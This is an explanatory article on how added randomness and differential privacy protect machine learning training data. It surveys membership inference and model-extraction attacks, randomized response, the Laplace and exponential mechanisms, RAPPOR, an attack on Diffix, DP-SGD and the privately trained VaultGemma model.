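# Randomized outputs as a way to withhold what a machine learning model has learned

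## What do a model's answers reveal, and what could randomness hide?

Organizations that train machine learning models often keep them on their own servers and let outsiders only send questions and receive answers. This protects less than it seems to, because the answers depend on the data behind the model. A persistent outsider can sometimes work backwards from them to one person's record or to a working copy of the model. Some defences add randomness to the answers or to the training so that nobody can confidently determine what produced an answer.

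Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on the records of 10,000 past patients. Each record (one item of training data) lists a patient's symptoms, test results and the doctors' diagnosis. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs match the recorded diagnoses as closely as possible. Afterwards, a doctor at another clinic can send a new patient's symptoms and get a diagnosis without seeing the weights or the records. This kind of access is a *query interface*, usually called an API.

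What comes back varies. It may be a bare label, such as "pneumonia". Many interfaces add a probability for every possible label, also called a confidence value. Four of the five machine learning services that Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, examined did so. Underneath the probabilities lie logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each option. The usual conversion turns a logit z_i into the probability

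p_i = e^(z_i/t) / Σ_j e^(z_j/t),

where t is a setting called the temperature. If pneumonia, bronchitis and asthma have logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. The order stays the same and the differences shrink.

Language models calculate probabilities in the same way, but for tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of diagnoses. The system picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. So a chatbot's answers are usually random already, while a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same question.

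### Three secrets

In *Privacy and machine learning*, Papernot and Goodfellow explain the privacy problem with an imaginary patient, Jane Smith. Suppose her record is one of the hospital's 10,000. She and the hospital might want to keep three things from the people who send queries.

*Membership* is the fact that the hospital trained the model on Jane's record. For a general diagnostic model, this reveals only that she was once a patient there. But if the hospital trained the model only on people with one disease, say to work out drug doses, anyone who learns that Jane's record was used also learns that she has the disease, as Shokri, Stronati and colleagues point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). Jane would not want an employer or an insurer to find that out.

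*Contents* are what the record states: her test results, her diagnosis, the doctor's remarks. An outsider who wants the contents starts with less, perhaps only a name. Jane and the hospital both have reason to keep the contents from everybody. The danger is greatest with models that generate text, because a language model trained on doctors' notes could reproduce a note word for word. A classifier that picks one of a hundred diagnoses can output little of a medical history.

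*Skill* is the ability to diagnose. It matters little to Jane, but it matters to the hospital, which may have spent years collecting and labelling data and may charge for each query. A rival with a copy of the model could use it without paying for either. Tramèr and colleagues list avoiding query fees among the motives for copying a model, along with two that apply even when nobody is selling anything. A copy of a spam filter helps a spammer get past the original, and a copy of any model can make attacks on its training data easier.

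A fourth thing one might wish to hide is what a general pattern reveals about individuals. In *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy*, Papernot and Thakurta contrast the general pattern that smokers are more likely to have heart disease with the particular fact that Jane Smith has it. A model that has learned the pattern reveals something about every smoker, including those whose records were not in its training data. Shokri and colleagues note that no useful model can avoid this.

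The model's skill also consists of such patterns. A defence that hides Jane but keeps the model useful must therefore still reveal them, and a rival can collect them like any other user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for differential privacy, a formal limit on how far any one record can shift the odds of any output. Differential privacy protects the training data but gives no guarantee against someone copying the model.

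### How membership leaks

*Membership inference* means deciding from a model's outputs whether a record the attacker already holds was in the model's training data. The attack works because training pushes the outputs towards the right answers on the training records in particular. For example, the hospital's model might put 98% on Jane's diagnosis when given her record, but 70% on the same diagnosis for a similar patient from another hospital. The crudest attack labels every record that gets a very confident answer a member, and according to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), this does nearly as well as much more elaborate methods.

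Shokri and colleagues built one of the elaborate attacks. An attacker has no list of the target model's training records, and so can't learn from them how much confidence is suspicious for that model. The researchers therefore trained "shadow models" whose training records they knew. They collected data resembling the target's and used the same commercial service to train the shadow models on parts of it (20 for shopping records, 10 for hospital records). They then queried each shadow model with records from its own training set and records outside it, labeled the answers "in" or "out", and trained another classifier to tell the two apart. Finally, they queried the real target and gave its answers to that classifier. An attacker without similar data can generate it by altering random records until the target classifies them confidently, which takes about 156 queries per record.

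The main experiment used shopping histories sorted into 100 customer types, with 10,000 records in the training set. Half of the records the attacker had to judge were members of that set, so guessing would be right half the time. Against a model from Google's service, 94% of the records that the attack named as members were members, in the median customer type. Against Amazon's service in its default setting, 74% were. The attack identified almost every member in both cases. The team also attacked a Google-built model that predicted the main procedure of Texas hospital patients. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70% of the patients that the attack named as members were members, and for over twenty procedures, more than 85% were.

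These numbers don't apply to every model, and the same paper has cases where the attack failed completely. When the researchers sorted the same shoppers into two types instead of 100, only 50.5% of the people the attack named as members were members, about what guessing would achieve. Models of census incomes and handwritten digits also leaked almost nothing. Much of the difference comes from overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training records and on new ones. The 100-type model scored nearly 100% on its training records and 66% on new ones, while the two-type model scored 98% on new ones. But overfitting doesn't explain everything, since one of the Amazon models was more overfitted than Google's and leaked less. A small gap also doesn't guarantee that a model will protect everyone in its training data. Papernot and Thakurta stress that good performance on new data is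 an average, while privacy has to hold even for a patient who resembles nobody else.

Shokri and colleagues tested whether giving less detailed answers would protect a hospital model of their own. When the model returned its full list of probabilities, the attack sorted members from non-members correctly 83% of the time. Returning only the label reduced this to 73%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing, because the model's mistakes on members differ from its mistakes on non-members. Flattening the probabilities with a temperature of 20 reduced it to 76%. Penalizing large weights during training worked better, lowering the attack's accuracy to 66% and leaving the model slightly more accurate than before. A penalty five times as strong lowered the attack's accuracy to 52%, but the model's own accuracy fell from 56% to 35%.

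Average accuracy may be the wrong measure of an attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that an attack should be judged by how many training-set members it identifies while almost never flagging an outsider, and they found that most earlier attacks do poorly on that test. Suppose an insurer checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training data. A false-alarm rate of only 1% would wrongly flag 99 people, so the attack would need to find most of the 100 members to be useful.

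Membership inference attacks usually do not work well on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for comparison, far more than a normal attacker could afford. They measured how often the attack ranked a random training example above a random example that was not in the training data. Guessing would score 0.5, and under ordinary training conditions the attack never reached 0.7.

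Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the attacker an even greater advantage. They re-ran a stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and substituted into the data one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They then compared the result with the official run, which had the same training data except for the substitutions. No real attacker has such a closely matched model for comparison. For documents included once, the comparison identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate. At those rates, the insurer would find about four of the hundred, mixed in with 99 false alarms. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of text raised the detection rate to 31.4%, which is no longer negligible. Attacks with no comparison model performed close to guessing.

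Repetition probably explains why these results differ from the alarming ones of 2016. Classifiers often make many passes over a small dataset; one of Shokri and colleagues' networks made up to 200. Hayes and colleagues raised their attack's score from 0.62 to 0.74 by training a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the attack caught most documents once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. Attackers can also detect a *collection* of documents more easily than a single one. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to do so four times out of five. So an attacker may be able to tell that a model trained on a hospital's whole archive, even though a single note about Jane in a huge body of text is hard to spot.

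### Copying the text and copying the skill

In *training-data extraction*, the attacker gets a model to output text or images from its training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how exposed a record is to extraction and how exposed it is to membership inference, even though extraction seems like a stronger form of the same attack. A defence that passes a test for membership leaks therefore still needs to be tested separately for extraction.

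*Model extraction* copies a model's skill by building a second model from the first one's answers to queries. Simple models can be copied with school algebra. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, has one unknown weight for each of its d inputs, plus an unknown constant. Each exact probability it returns gives one equation, so d + 1 random queries are normally enough to recover the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues trained two such models on Amazon's service as stand-ins for a victim's, then copied them with 650 and 1,485 queries. The smaller job took 70 seconds. When the interface returned only labels, the copies still agreed with the originals more than 99% of the time for several kinds of model, but copying took up to 100 times as many queries.

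The usual way to copy a large model's skill is *distillation*, in which one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student has to give similar answers, but it does not need the same weights or even the same design. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones. Distillation becomes a kind of theft when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it. The skill is hard to defend because the rival is collecting the same answers that the hospital sells, and its queries may look like those of any busy customer.

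### Where randomness can enter

The basic reason for adding randomness, according to Papernot and Goodfellow, is that an observer can no longer tell whether a feature of the model's behaviour came from the training data or from chance. The hospital can add randomness at three points, and which one it chooses determines what it can safely expose afterwards.

The earliest place to add randomness is the data. Before training starts, the hospital could replace some of the recorded diagnoses with random ones. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practitioners' guide to differential privacy, describes this as protection for labels only. It gives Jane some deniability about her diagnosis, but treats her symptoms and test results as public and does not hide that she is in the dataset. Randomizing whole records would protect more, but few people do it in machine learning because, as *Differential Privacy in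 Machine Learning* (2025) explains, so much noise may leave nothing to learn.

The hospital can also add noise during training, which consists of many small corrections to the weights. For each correction, it can cap any one record's contribution and add random noise to the total. Everything that comes out of such training has the same protection, so the hospital could answer unlimited queries or publish the weights.

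The hospital can also leave the model alone and randomize its answers. This only makes sense if the weights stay secret. *How to DP-fy ML* rates this option the least harmful to accuracy, provided the number of answers is limited, since each one uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. A chatbot's ordinary sampling also adds randomness at this stage, as does deliberately altering answers to spoil a rival's copy of the model, but neither keeps track of a privacy budget.

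A hospital choosing among these kinds of randomness needs to know which of the three secrets each one protects and how many wrong diagnoses it will cause.

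## How does a random answer hide a true one?

Survey researchers had a simpler version of the hospital's problem long before machine learning. They wanted to know how common some embarrassing or illegal behaviour was, but people refused to answer or lied. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) suggested letting chance falsify some of the answers. Each respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see, then says only yes or no. With probability p the spinner points to "true" and the respondent answers truthfully; otherwise it points to "false" and the respondent gives the opposite answer.

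Suppose the question is whether someone has used an illegal drug, and p is 3/4. On average, three quarters of the users will say yes, and so will one quarter of the non-users. If π is the true share of users, the expected share of yes answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = 1/4 + π/2.

The researchers know p, so they can solve for π. Their estimate is

π̂ = (share of yes answers − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

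If 40% say yes, the estimated share of users is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50, or 30%. The researchers learn much less about any one respondent. Someone who says yes has a 56% chance of being a user, and someone who says no has a 12.5% chance.

The estimate is less precise than an ordinary survey's. The share of yes answers among n people has a variance of λ(1 − λ)/n, and dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies it:

Var(π̂) = λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²).

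The first term on the right is the error in any survey of n people, and the second is the error the spinner adds. In the example they are 0.21/n and 0.75/n, so the spinner causes most of the error. The survey needs about 4.6 times as many respondents (0.96/0.21) as one in which everybody answers directly and honestly. With 1,000 respondents, the standard deviation is 3.1 percentage points instead of 1.4. Moving p closer to 1/2 hides more about each respondent but increases the error, and at exactly 1/2 the answers contain no information.

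Warner proposed the method because people don't always answer honestly. In one of his calculations, 60% of 1,000 respondents belong to the sensitive group. If a tenth of that group denied belonging to it, a direct survey's estimate would be six percentage points too low on average, and asking more people wouldn't correct this. A randomized survey's mean squared error would be 40% of the direct survey's with p = 0.7, but 62% larger than the direct survey's with p = 0.6. Both comparisons assume that everyone answers honestly when using the spinner, which Warner left for experiments to test.

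### How much one record can matter

Differential privacy puts a number on this kind of deniability. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, define it for any procedure M that uses randomness. Take two datasets x and y that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

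Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

Either x or y can be the larger dataset, so the extra record cannot raise or lower the probability of any result by much. The probabilities come only from the procedure's own randomness, so the guarantee holds even against someone who knows every other record.

In the survey, the interviewer already knows who took part and only the answer needs hiding, so x and y differ in one person's true answer instead. A user says yes with probability 3/4 and a non-user with probability 1/4, a ratio of 3. For a no, the two probabilities are swapped. The survey therefore has ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. One answer can multiply or divide an observer's odds that someone is a user by at most 3. An observer who thinks that 30% of people are users starts with odds of 3 to 7, and a yes raises them to 9 to 7, or the 56% from before.

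The δ allows for rare failures, and it has to be tiny. A procedure that picks one of 10,000 records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, though it always exposes somebody. Dwork and Roth call values of δ around one over the number of records "very dangerous" for this reason.

They also show that a procedure without randomness can give a guarantee like this only if it ignores the data. Otherwise, at least two datasets produce different outputs. If the first is changed into the second one record at a time, the output must change at some step. Someone who knows all the other records at that step can work out the remaining one from the output.

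Later processing can't weaken the guarantee, as long as nobody uses the original data again. If someone applies a function f to the output, the result falls in a set S exactly when the original output falls in some other set T, and the definition already covers T. The guarantee therefore limits membership inference attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet, because an attacker's classifier is just another function of the output. If a whole system has ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, and an attack names Jane as a member 1% of the time when her record is absent, it can name her at most 3% of the time when her record is present.

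### Noisy numbers and random choices

Warner's respondents didn't have to trust anyone with their true answers. A hospital already has the true records, so it can add randomness to a total instead of to each patient's answer.

Say it wants to publish how many of its 10,000 patients had pneumonia. An exact count looks harmless, but a person who also obtains the count for everyone except Jane can subtract one from the other. The *Laplace mechanism* publishes

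f(x) + Y, where Y has density (1/2b) · e^(−|y|/b) and b = Δf/ε.

Here f(x) is the true number, and Δf, the *sensitivity* of f, is the most that one record can change that number. For a count, Δf is 1. If 812 patients had pneumonia and the hospital chooses ε = 0.5, then b is 2. The published number will be off by two patients on average, and by more than six only about 5% of the time. Without Jane, the true count might be 811, which would shift the whole probability curve by one and change the density at any point by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

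Laplace noise added to the total would be the same size for a million patients, whereas the noise in Warner's method grows with the number of people because everyone contributes some. At ε = ln 3, randomizing 10,000 answers separately gives the estimated count a standard deviation of about 87 patients, compared with 1.3 for adding Laplace noise to the total. The count is therefore much more accurate when someone can be trusted to hold the true answers, which explains why randomizing training labels one by one can sacrifice a lot of accuracy to protect them.

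If each person appears in only one of several counts, publishing them all requires no more noise in each than publishing a single count. Dwork and Roth calculate that a national census could publish counts for 10,000 first names with ε = 1 and have a 95% chance that every count is within about 12 of the truth. But one patient may have many medical conditions, so publishing counts for 100 conditions could require 100 times as much noise in each.

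Adding noise makes no sense for some outputs. There is no way to add 0.7 to a diagnosis. Even with numbers, a small error can ruin the answer. Dwork and Roth imagine a pumpkin seller with one customer who will pay $3.01 and three who will pay $1. A price of $3.01 brings in $3.01, but a price of $3.02 brings in nothing. The *exponential mechanism* avoids the problem by giving each option r a score u(x, r) and choosing at random, with better options more likely:

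Pr[r] = e^(εu(x, r)/2Δu) / Σ_s e^(εu(x, s)/2Δu),

where the sum runs over all the options s, and Δu is the most that one record can change any option's score. This has the same form as the formula for turning logits into probabilities, with 2Δu/ε as the temperature. The 2 is there because one record can change both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

Suppose a small clinic wants to name its most common diagnosis. It has 30 cases of pneumonia, 28 of bronchitis and 20 of asthma, and it uses those counts as scores. With ε = 1, it names pneumonia 73% of the time, bronchitis 27% and asthma 0.5%. If every count were ten times as large, it would name the wrong diagnosis about once in 22,000 tries. So at the same level of privacy, wrong answers are more common when the top scores are close.

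Another way to choose is to add Laplace noise to every count and announce only which noisy count is highest. Dwork and Roth prove that noise with b = 1/ε is enough, however many conditions are on the list, as long as the other noisy counts stay secret.

### Asking again

All of these guarantees weaken when the same data produce more than one answer. If two procedures with separate randomness have losses ε₁ and ε₂, the probability of any pair of outputs can change by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂. The ε values therefore add up, as do the δ values. This rule, called *composition*, is the reason for a privacy budget.

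The survey's protection can disappear quickly if a person answers the same question repeatedly. After 25 answers, each with a fresh spin, the majority answer is wrong only about 0.3% of the time. By the addition rule, ε is 25 × ln 3, or about 27.5, so the answers could in principle change someone's odds by a factor of about 850 billion. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, consider a person who gives 75 yes answers out of 100. Each yes multiplies the odds by 3 and each no divides them by 3, which leaves a factor of 3^50. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the chance that the truth is no is about 1.4 in a trillion trillion.

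Adding up the ε values assumes that every answer gives away as much as possible in the same direction. In practice, some answers point the wrong way and partly cancel the others. Dwork and Roth use this to prove a better bound for many small losses. After k answers, each with loss ε and no δ, the total loss is at most

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

with a failure allowance of δ′, which the analyst can choose. For small ε, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. If a person's data end up in 10,000 separate databases over a lifetime, each can have an ε of about 1/800 and still keep the total around 1, with a δ′ of e^−32. Simple addition would allow each only 1/10,000. The bound holds even when an attacker chooses every question after seeing the previous answers. But it is no help with Warner's survey, where the loss per answer is so large that the formula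 gives a worse result than addition.

### Fresh noise and fixed noise

The obvious way to stop someone from averaging out the randomness is to randomize the answer once and give that same answer every time. Erlingsson and colleagues built this into RAPPOR, which Google used in its Chrome browser to find out, among other things, which homepages malicious software was setting.

The browser turns the homepage's address into a string of bits. It then replaces some of the bits with random ones, stores the result and uses it from then on in place of the true string. For each report, it randomizes the stored bits again before sending them, because the same unusual string arriving every day would identify the browser. Someone who collects enough reports can average away this second round of noise, but will only recover the stored string.

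With Chrome's homepage settings, one report had an ε of 0.53. For an unlimited number of reports on the same homepage, the limit is

2h · ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2)),

where h = 2 is the number of bits that an address can set and f = 0.75 is the chance that a coin flip replaces a bit. This comes to about 2.04. With fresh noise on the true string, simple addition would pass that figure at the fourth report. The statistics are correspondingly coarse. About 14 million browsers reported each day, and a homepage had to be on roughly 14,000 of them before Google could detect it.

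Fixed noise works less well when the true answer changes. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of asking people their age in days, every day. The true answer changes daily, so each day produces a new random answer. Because the true answers are so closely related, the random answers together eventually reveal the person's age. A person who takes part from several devices also reveals more than intended, because each device makes its own random choices.

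Diffix, a commercial system for querying databases, relied much more heavily on fixed noise. It was meant to let analysts ask unlimited questions and get answers with little noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), by the system's designers, describes two types of noise, both added for each condition in a question (such as "age = 37"). *Static* noise depends only on the condition, so repeating the question gives the same noise, and averaging the answers doesn't remove it. But if all the noise were static, most of it would cancel when an analyst subtracted the answers to two similar questions. Diffix therefore adds *dynamic* noise, which also depends on exactly which people match the question.

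The dynamic noise turned out to leak information. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postcode and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode don't have HIV, then asks again leaving out 37-year-olds. If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so the same people match both questions and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If Bob doesn't have HIV, the groups differ by one person and the dynamic noise doesn't cancel. When the attacker knows five facts about Bob instead of two, the difference between the answers has a variance of 2 if he has HIV and 12 if he doesn't, so the attacker can infer his status from the size of the noise.

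The answers to a single pair of questions are weak evidence, and repeating the questions exactly gives the same answers. The researchers therefore added conditions that exclude nobody, such as "postcode is not 10001" in a question that already specifies another postcode. Each added condition produces new noise. The difference between the two answers stays the same, apart from rounding, if Bob has HIV, and varies if he doesn't.

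They tested the attack on their own implementation of Diffix. In one set of US census records, an attacker who knew the ten other facts about each person correctly inferred the income class of 87% of people. That is a lot of background knowledge, but in a set of credit applications, six facts were enough to make correct inferences about 93% of people. A version limited to 32 questions per person was right 92% of the time, but could target only 55% of people. A limit on the number of questions would therefore have to be very strict to help.

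Diffix's designers objected that an earlier version of the attack, without the extra conditions, relied on assumptions that rarely hold in real data. Their objection had merit, since that version was right only 64% to 69% of the time on the four datasets that Gadotti and colleagues tried. The later version needs weaker assumptions and checks them before making a guess, so the objection doesn't show that Diffix is safe.

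RAPPOR and Diffix both keep their noise fixed, but only RAPPOR limits what the fixed answer can reveal. In RAPPOR, a browser randomizes its homepage with known probabilities and computes every later report from the result alone. Diffix calculates its noise from the data it is meant to protect, and a reworded question gets new noise. Blocking such rewordings is hard because it can itself reveal data. If Diffix removed the condition "age is not 15" whenever it excluded nobody, an analyst could learn that the database contains no 15-year-olds.

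Even with better-designed noise, Diffix couldn't have kept its promise of unlimited, accurate answers. Gadotti and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Dinur and Nissim about a large class of query systems. If the noise in each answer is much smaller than the square root of the number of records, an attacker can reconstruct almost the whole dataset with a feasible number of questions. Dwork and Roth stress that such limits apply to every method of protecting data, including differential privacy.

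### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the output. People can still infer things about that person from general patterns, such as a link that a study finds between smoking and disease. Dwork and Roth don't count such an inference as a leak, even if it leads an insurer to raise a smoker's premiums, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record.

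A promise that nobody's beliefs about any individual will change would rule out even correcting someone who thinks that everybody has two left feet, to use Dwork and Roth's example. The actual promise is narrower, which may seem like an evasion, since the smoker pays more either way.

The guarantee applies to each record, so it is weaker for a person who has several. If Jane visited the hospital 20 times and each visit is a separate record, an ε of 0.1 per record becomes an ε of 2 for Jane. ε grows the same way for a family of patients, or for a fact that appears in many records.

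The size of ε matters just as much. Suppose Jane would have a 2% chance of losing her insurance if the hospital left her record out. With δ = 0, including it can raise that chance to at most 2.2% if ε is 0.1, or 6% if ε is ln 3. If ε is 15, the upper limit is far above 100%, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on her risk. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The definition doesn't support this promise at any useful ε, because it only limits how much including one person's record can change the odds.

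A large ε doesn't prove that a system leaks, though. Dwork and Roth point out that the worst case may involve a very unlikely output or a dataset that would never occur in practice. Papernot and Thakurta suggest that developers attack their own models to find out how much a particular attacker could learn. They add that this can't replace the mathematical guarantee, because a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one.

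## How much accuracy is lost when training itself is made private?

If every answer used up part of a fixed privacy budget, the hospital would eventually have to stop answering queries. It can avoid this by adding the noise during training. The usual method is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016 as a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks.

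In ordinary training, the computer takes a batch of records and works out a gradient for each one. The gradient lists, for every weight in the model, how fast the error on that record would grow if the weight increased. The computer averages the gradients, moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction and takes another batch. DP-SGD replaces the plain average with

g̃ = (1/B) · [ Σ_i g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C) + σC · N(0, I) ],

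where g_i is the gradient of record i, ‖g_i‖ is its length and B is the number of records in the batch. C is the clipping threshold: a gradient longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays as it is. N(0, I) stands for a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise multiplier σ sets how much of this noise to add.

Take a model with only two weights, a batch of four patients, C = 1 and σ = 1.

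| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Patient 2 | (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| Patient 3 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) |
| Patient 4 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (−0.3, 0.4) |
| Total | (1.8, 4.7) | | (−0.6, 1.5) |

Jane's record, however unusual, can shift the clipped total by a distance of at most 1, and the noise on each weight is typically about as large. Suppose the two random numbers are −0.8 and 0.6. The noisy total is then (−1.4, 2.1), and dividing by four gives (−0.35, 0.525). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.035 and the second falls by 0.0525.

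Every step uses some of the privacy budget, and training can take many thousands of steps. DP-SGD keeps the total down by choosing each batch at random. Jane's record is in only some of the batches and outsiders can't tell which, so each step reveals less about her than if every batch included her. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the final ε from the batch size, the number of records, the number of steps and the amount of noise.

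After a model is trained privately, using it to answer queries causes no further privacy loss, because running the model only processes the finished weights, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes. Training a new model on the same records does add to the privacy loss, and so does training several to find the best settings.

### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping changes what the model learns, even without noise. In the example, the plain average would have lowered the first weight, but the clipped average raises it because Jane's strong evidence now counts for little more than anyone else's. Larger batches don't correct this bias. Raising the threshold C would reduce it, but would increase the noise proportionally. A threshold that is too low may make it hard for training to settle on a good model, according to *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations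 with Differentially Private Training* (2026).

The noise also reduces accuracy, and a smaller ε requires more of it. Large models lose more accuracy because every weight receives noise, while clipping limits the combined length of a record's gradient however many weights there are. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) showed that when noise dominates training and the overall size of each update is scaled as in ordinary training, the useful part of the update shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the layer width.

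Bigger batches help because the noise is added once per batch and then divided by the batch size B. With four patients, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.25. With 4,000 similar patients, the clipped average would be the same but the noise's standard deviation would be 0.00025. Unless the hospital has more records to draw from, though, a bigger batch also includes Jane more often, which increases the privacy loss.

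McKenna, Huang and colleagues measured how these factors trade off in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025). They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, using 18 levels of noise. In their setup, each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens, and δ is 10⁻⁸. They trained with batches of 1,024 and calculated what larger batches would achieve, so many of their results are predictions.

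One study found that more computing can bring little improvement in private training unless the amount of data or ε also increases. With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, performance levelled off at about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and a model of 114 million weights. At 10²² operations, the best private model had about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. The usual recommendation is about 20 training tokens per weight, but for private training with ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

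Even giving up most of the privacy doesn't restore normal training. At ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to weights still behaved more like it did at ε = 1 than like it did without noise. McKenna and colleagues estimated that training a billion-weight model optimally might take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Without privacy, a similar effort could produce a model of about 20 billion weights.

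### What VaultGemma can and can't do

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a private model with a billion weights. Google trained it from scratch with DP-SGD on the 13 trillion tokens of text it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. It processed about 53,000 tokens per weight and used each sequence roughly four times. With a billion weights, the noise in one averaged update has a length of about 0.04 times the clipping threshold. With only 1,000 sequences per batch, the same noise multiplier would have produced noise about 19 times as long as the threshold, and therefore at least 19 times as long as the signal.

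The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | Protection | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | SocialIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, per 1,024-token sequence | 51.8% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 11.2% |
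| Gemma 3 1B | none | 71.3% | 61.0% | 49.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | none | 51.1% | 47.9% | not given | 6.0% |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now gives results comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. This slightly overstates VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where it scores almost nine points below GPT-2, a model from 2019. But the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 isn't entirely due to private training, because VaultGemma is based on the older Gemma 2 design.

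The largest loss in the table is in factual knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from a title. Another language model split the articles into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct on average, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%. VaultGemma did no better on science than the larger version of GPT-2, even though the Wikipedia articles were newer than GPT-2 and probably in VaultGemma's training data. VaultGemma was still their example of private pretraining in September 2026.

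In return, VaultGemma seems to repeat very little of its training text. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% changed. VaultGemma produced no matches, while every non-private Gemma model produced some. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in the announcement that if a fact is in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, VaultGemma can usually provide it.

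The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, but a long medical file would fill several sequences, and a person might appear in thousands. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately, so the guarantee weakens to an ε of 14 for a sequence that occurs seven times. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom.

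### Starting from an ordinary model

A hospital doesn't have 13 trillion tokens of notes, so it would more likely fine-tune (further train) an existing language model on its own records with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee would cover only the hospital's records, and the model could still reveal text from its original training.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were too recent to be in its original training data, and protected each 512-token sequence. The table shows the average percentage of claims that were correct in the articles it wrote afterwards.

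| Training | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private fine-tuning lost most of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning, and at ε = 8 the model did no better on AI topics than it had before. The private training didn't noticeably damage what the model had learned earlier.

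The private models also made false statements where they lacked a fact, rather than leaving it out. Human graders checked articles on AI topics that had scored 50% or higher on the automatic check. They found support in the source for 54% of the claims from the ordinary fine-tuned model, but only 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. For a hospital that wants to summarize patients' notes, false statements could be more dangerous than omissions.

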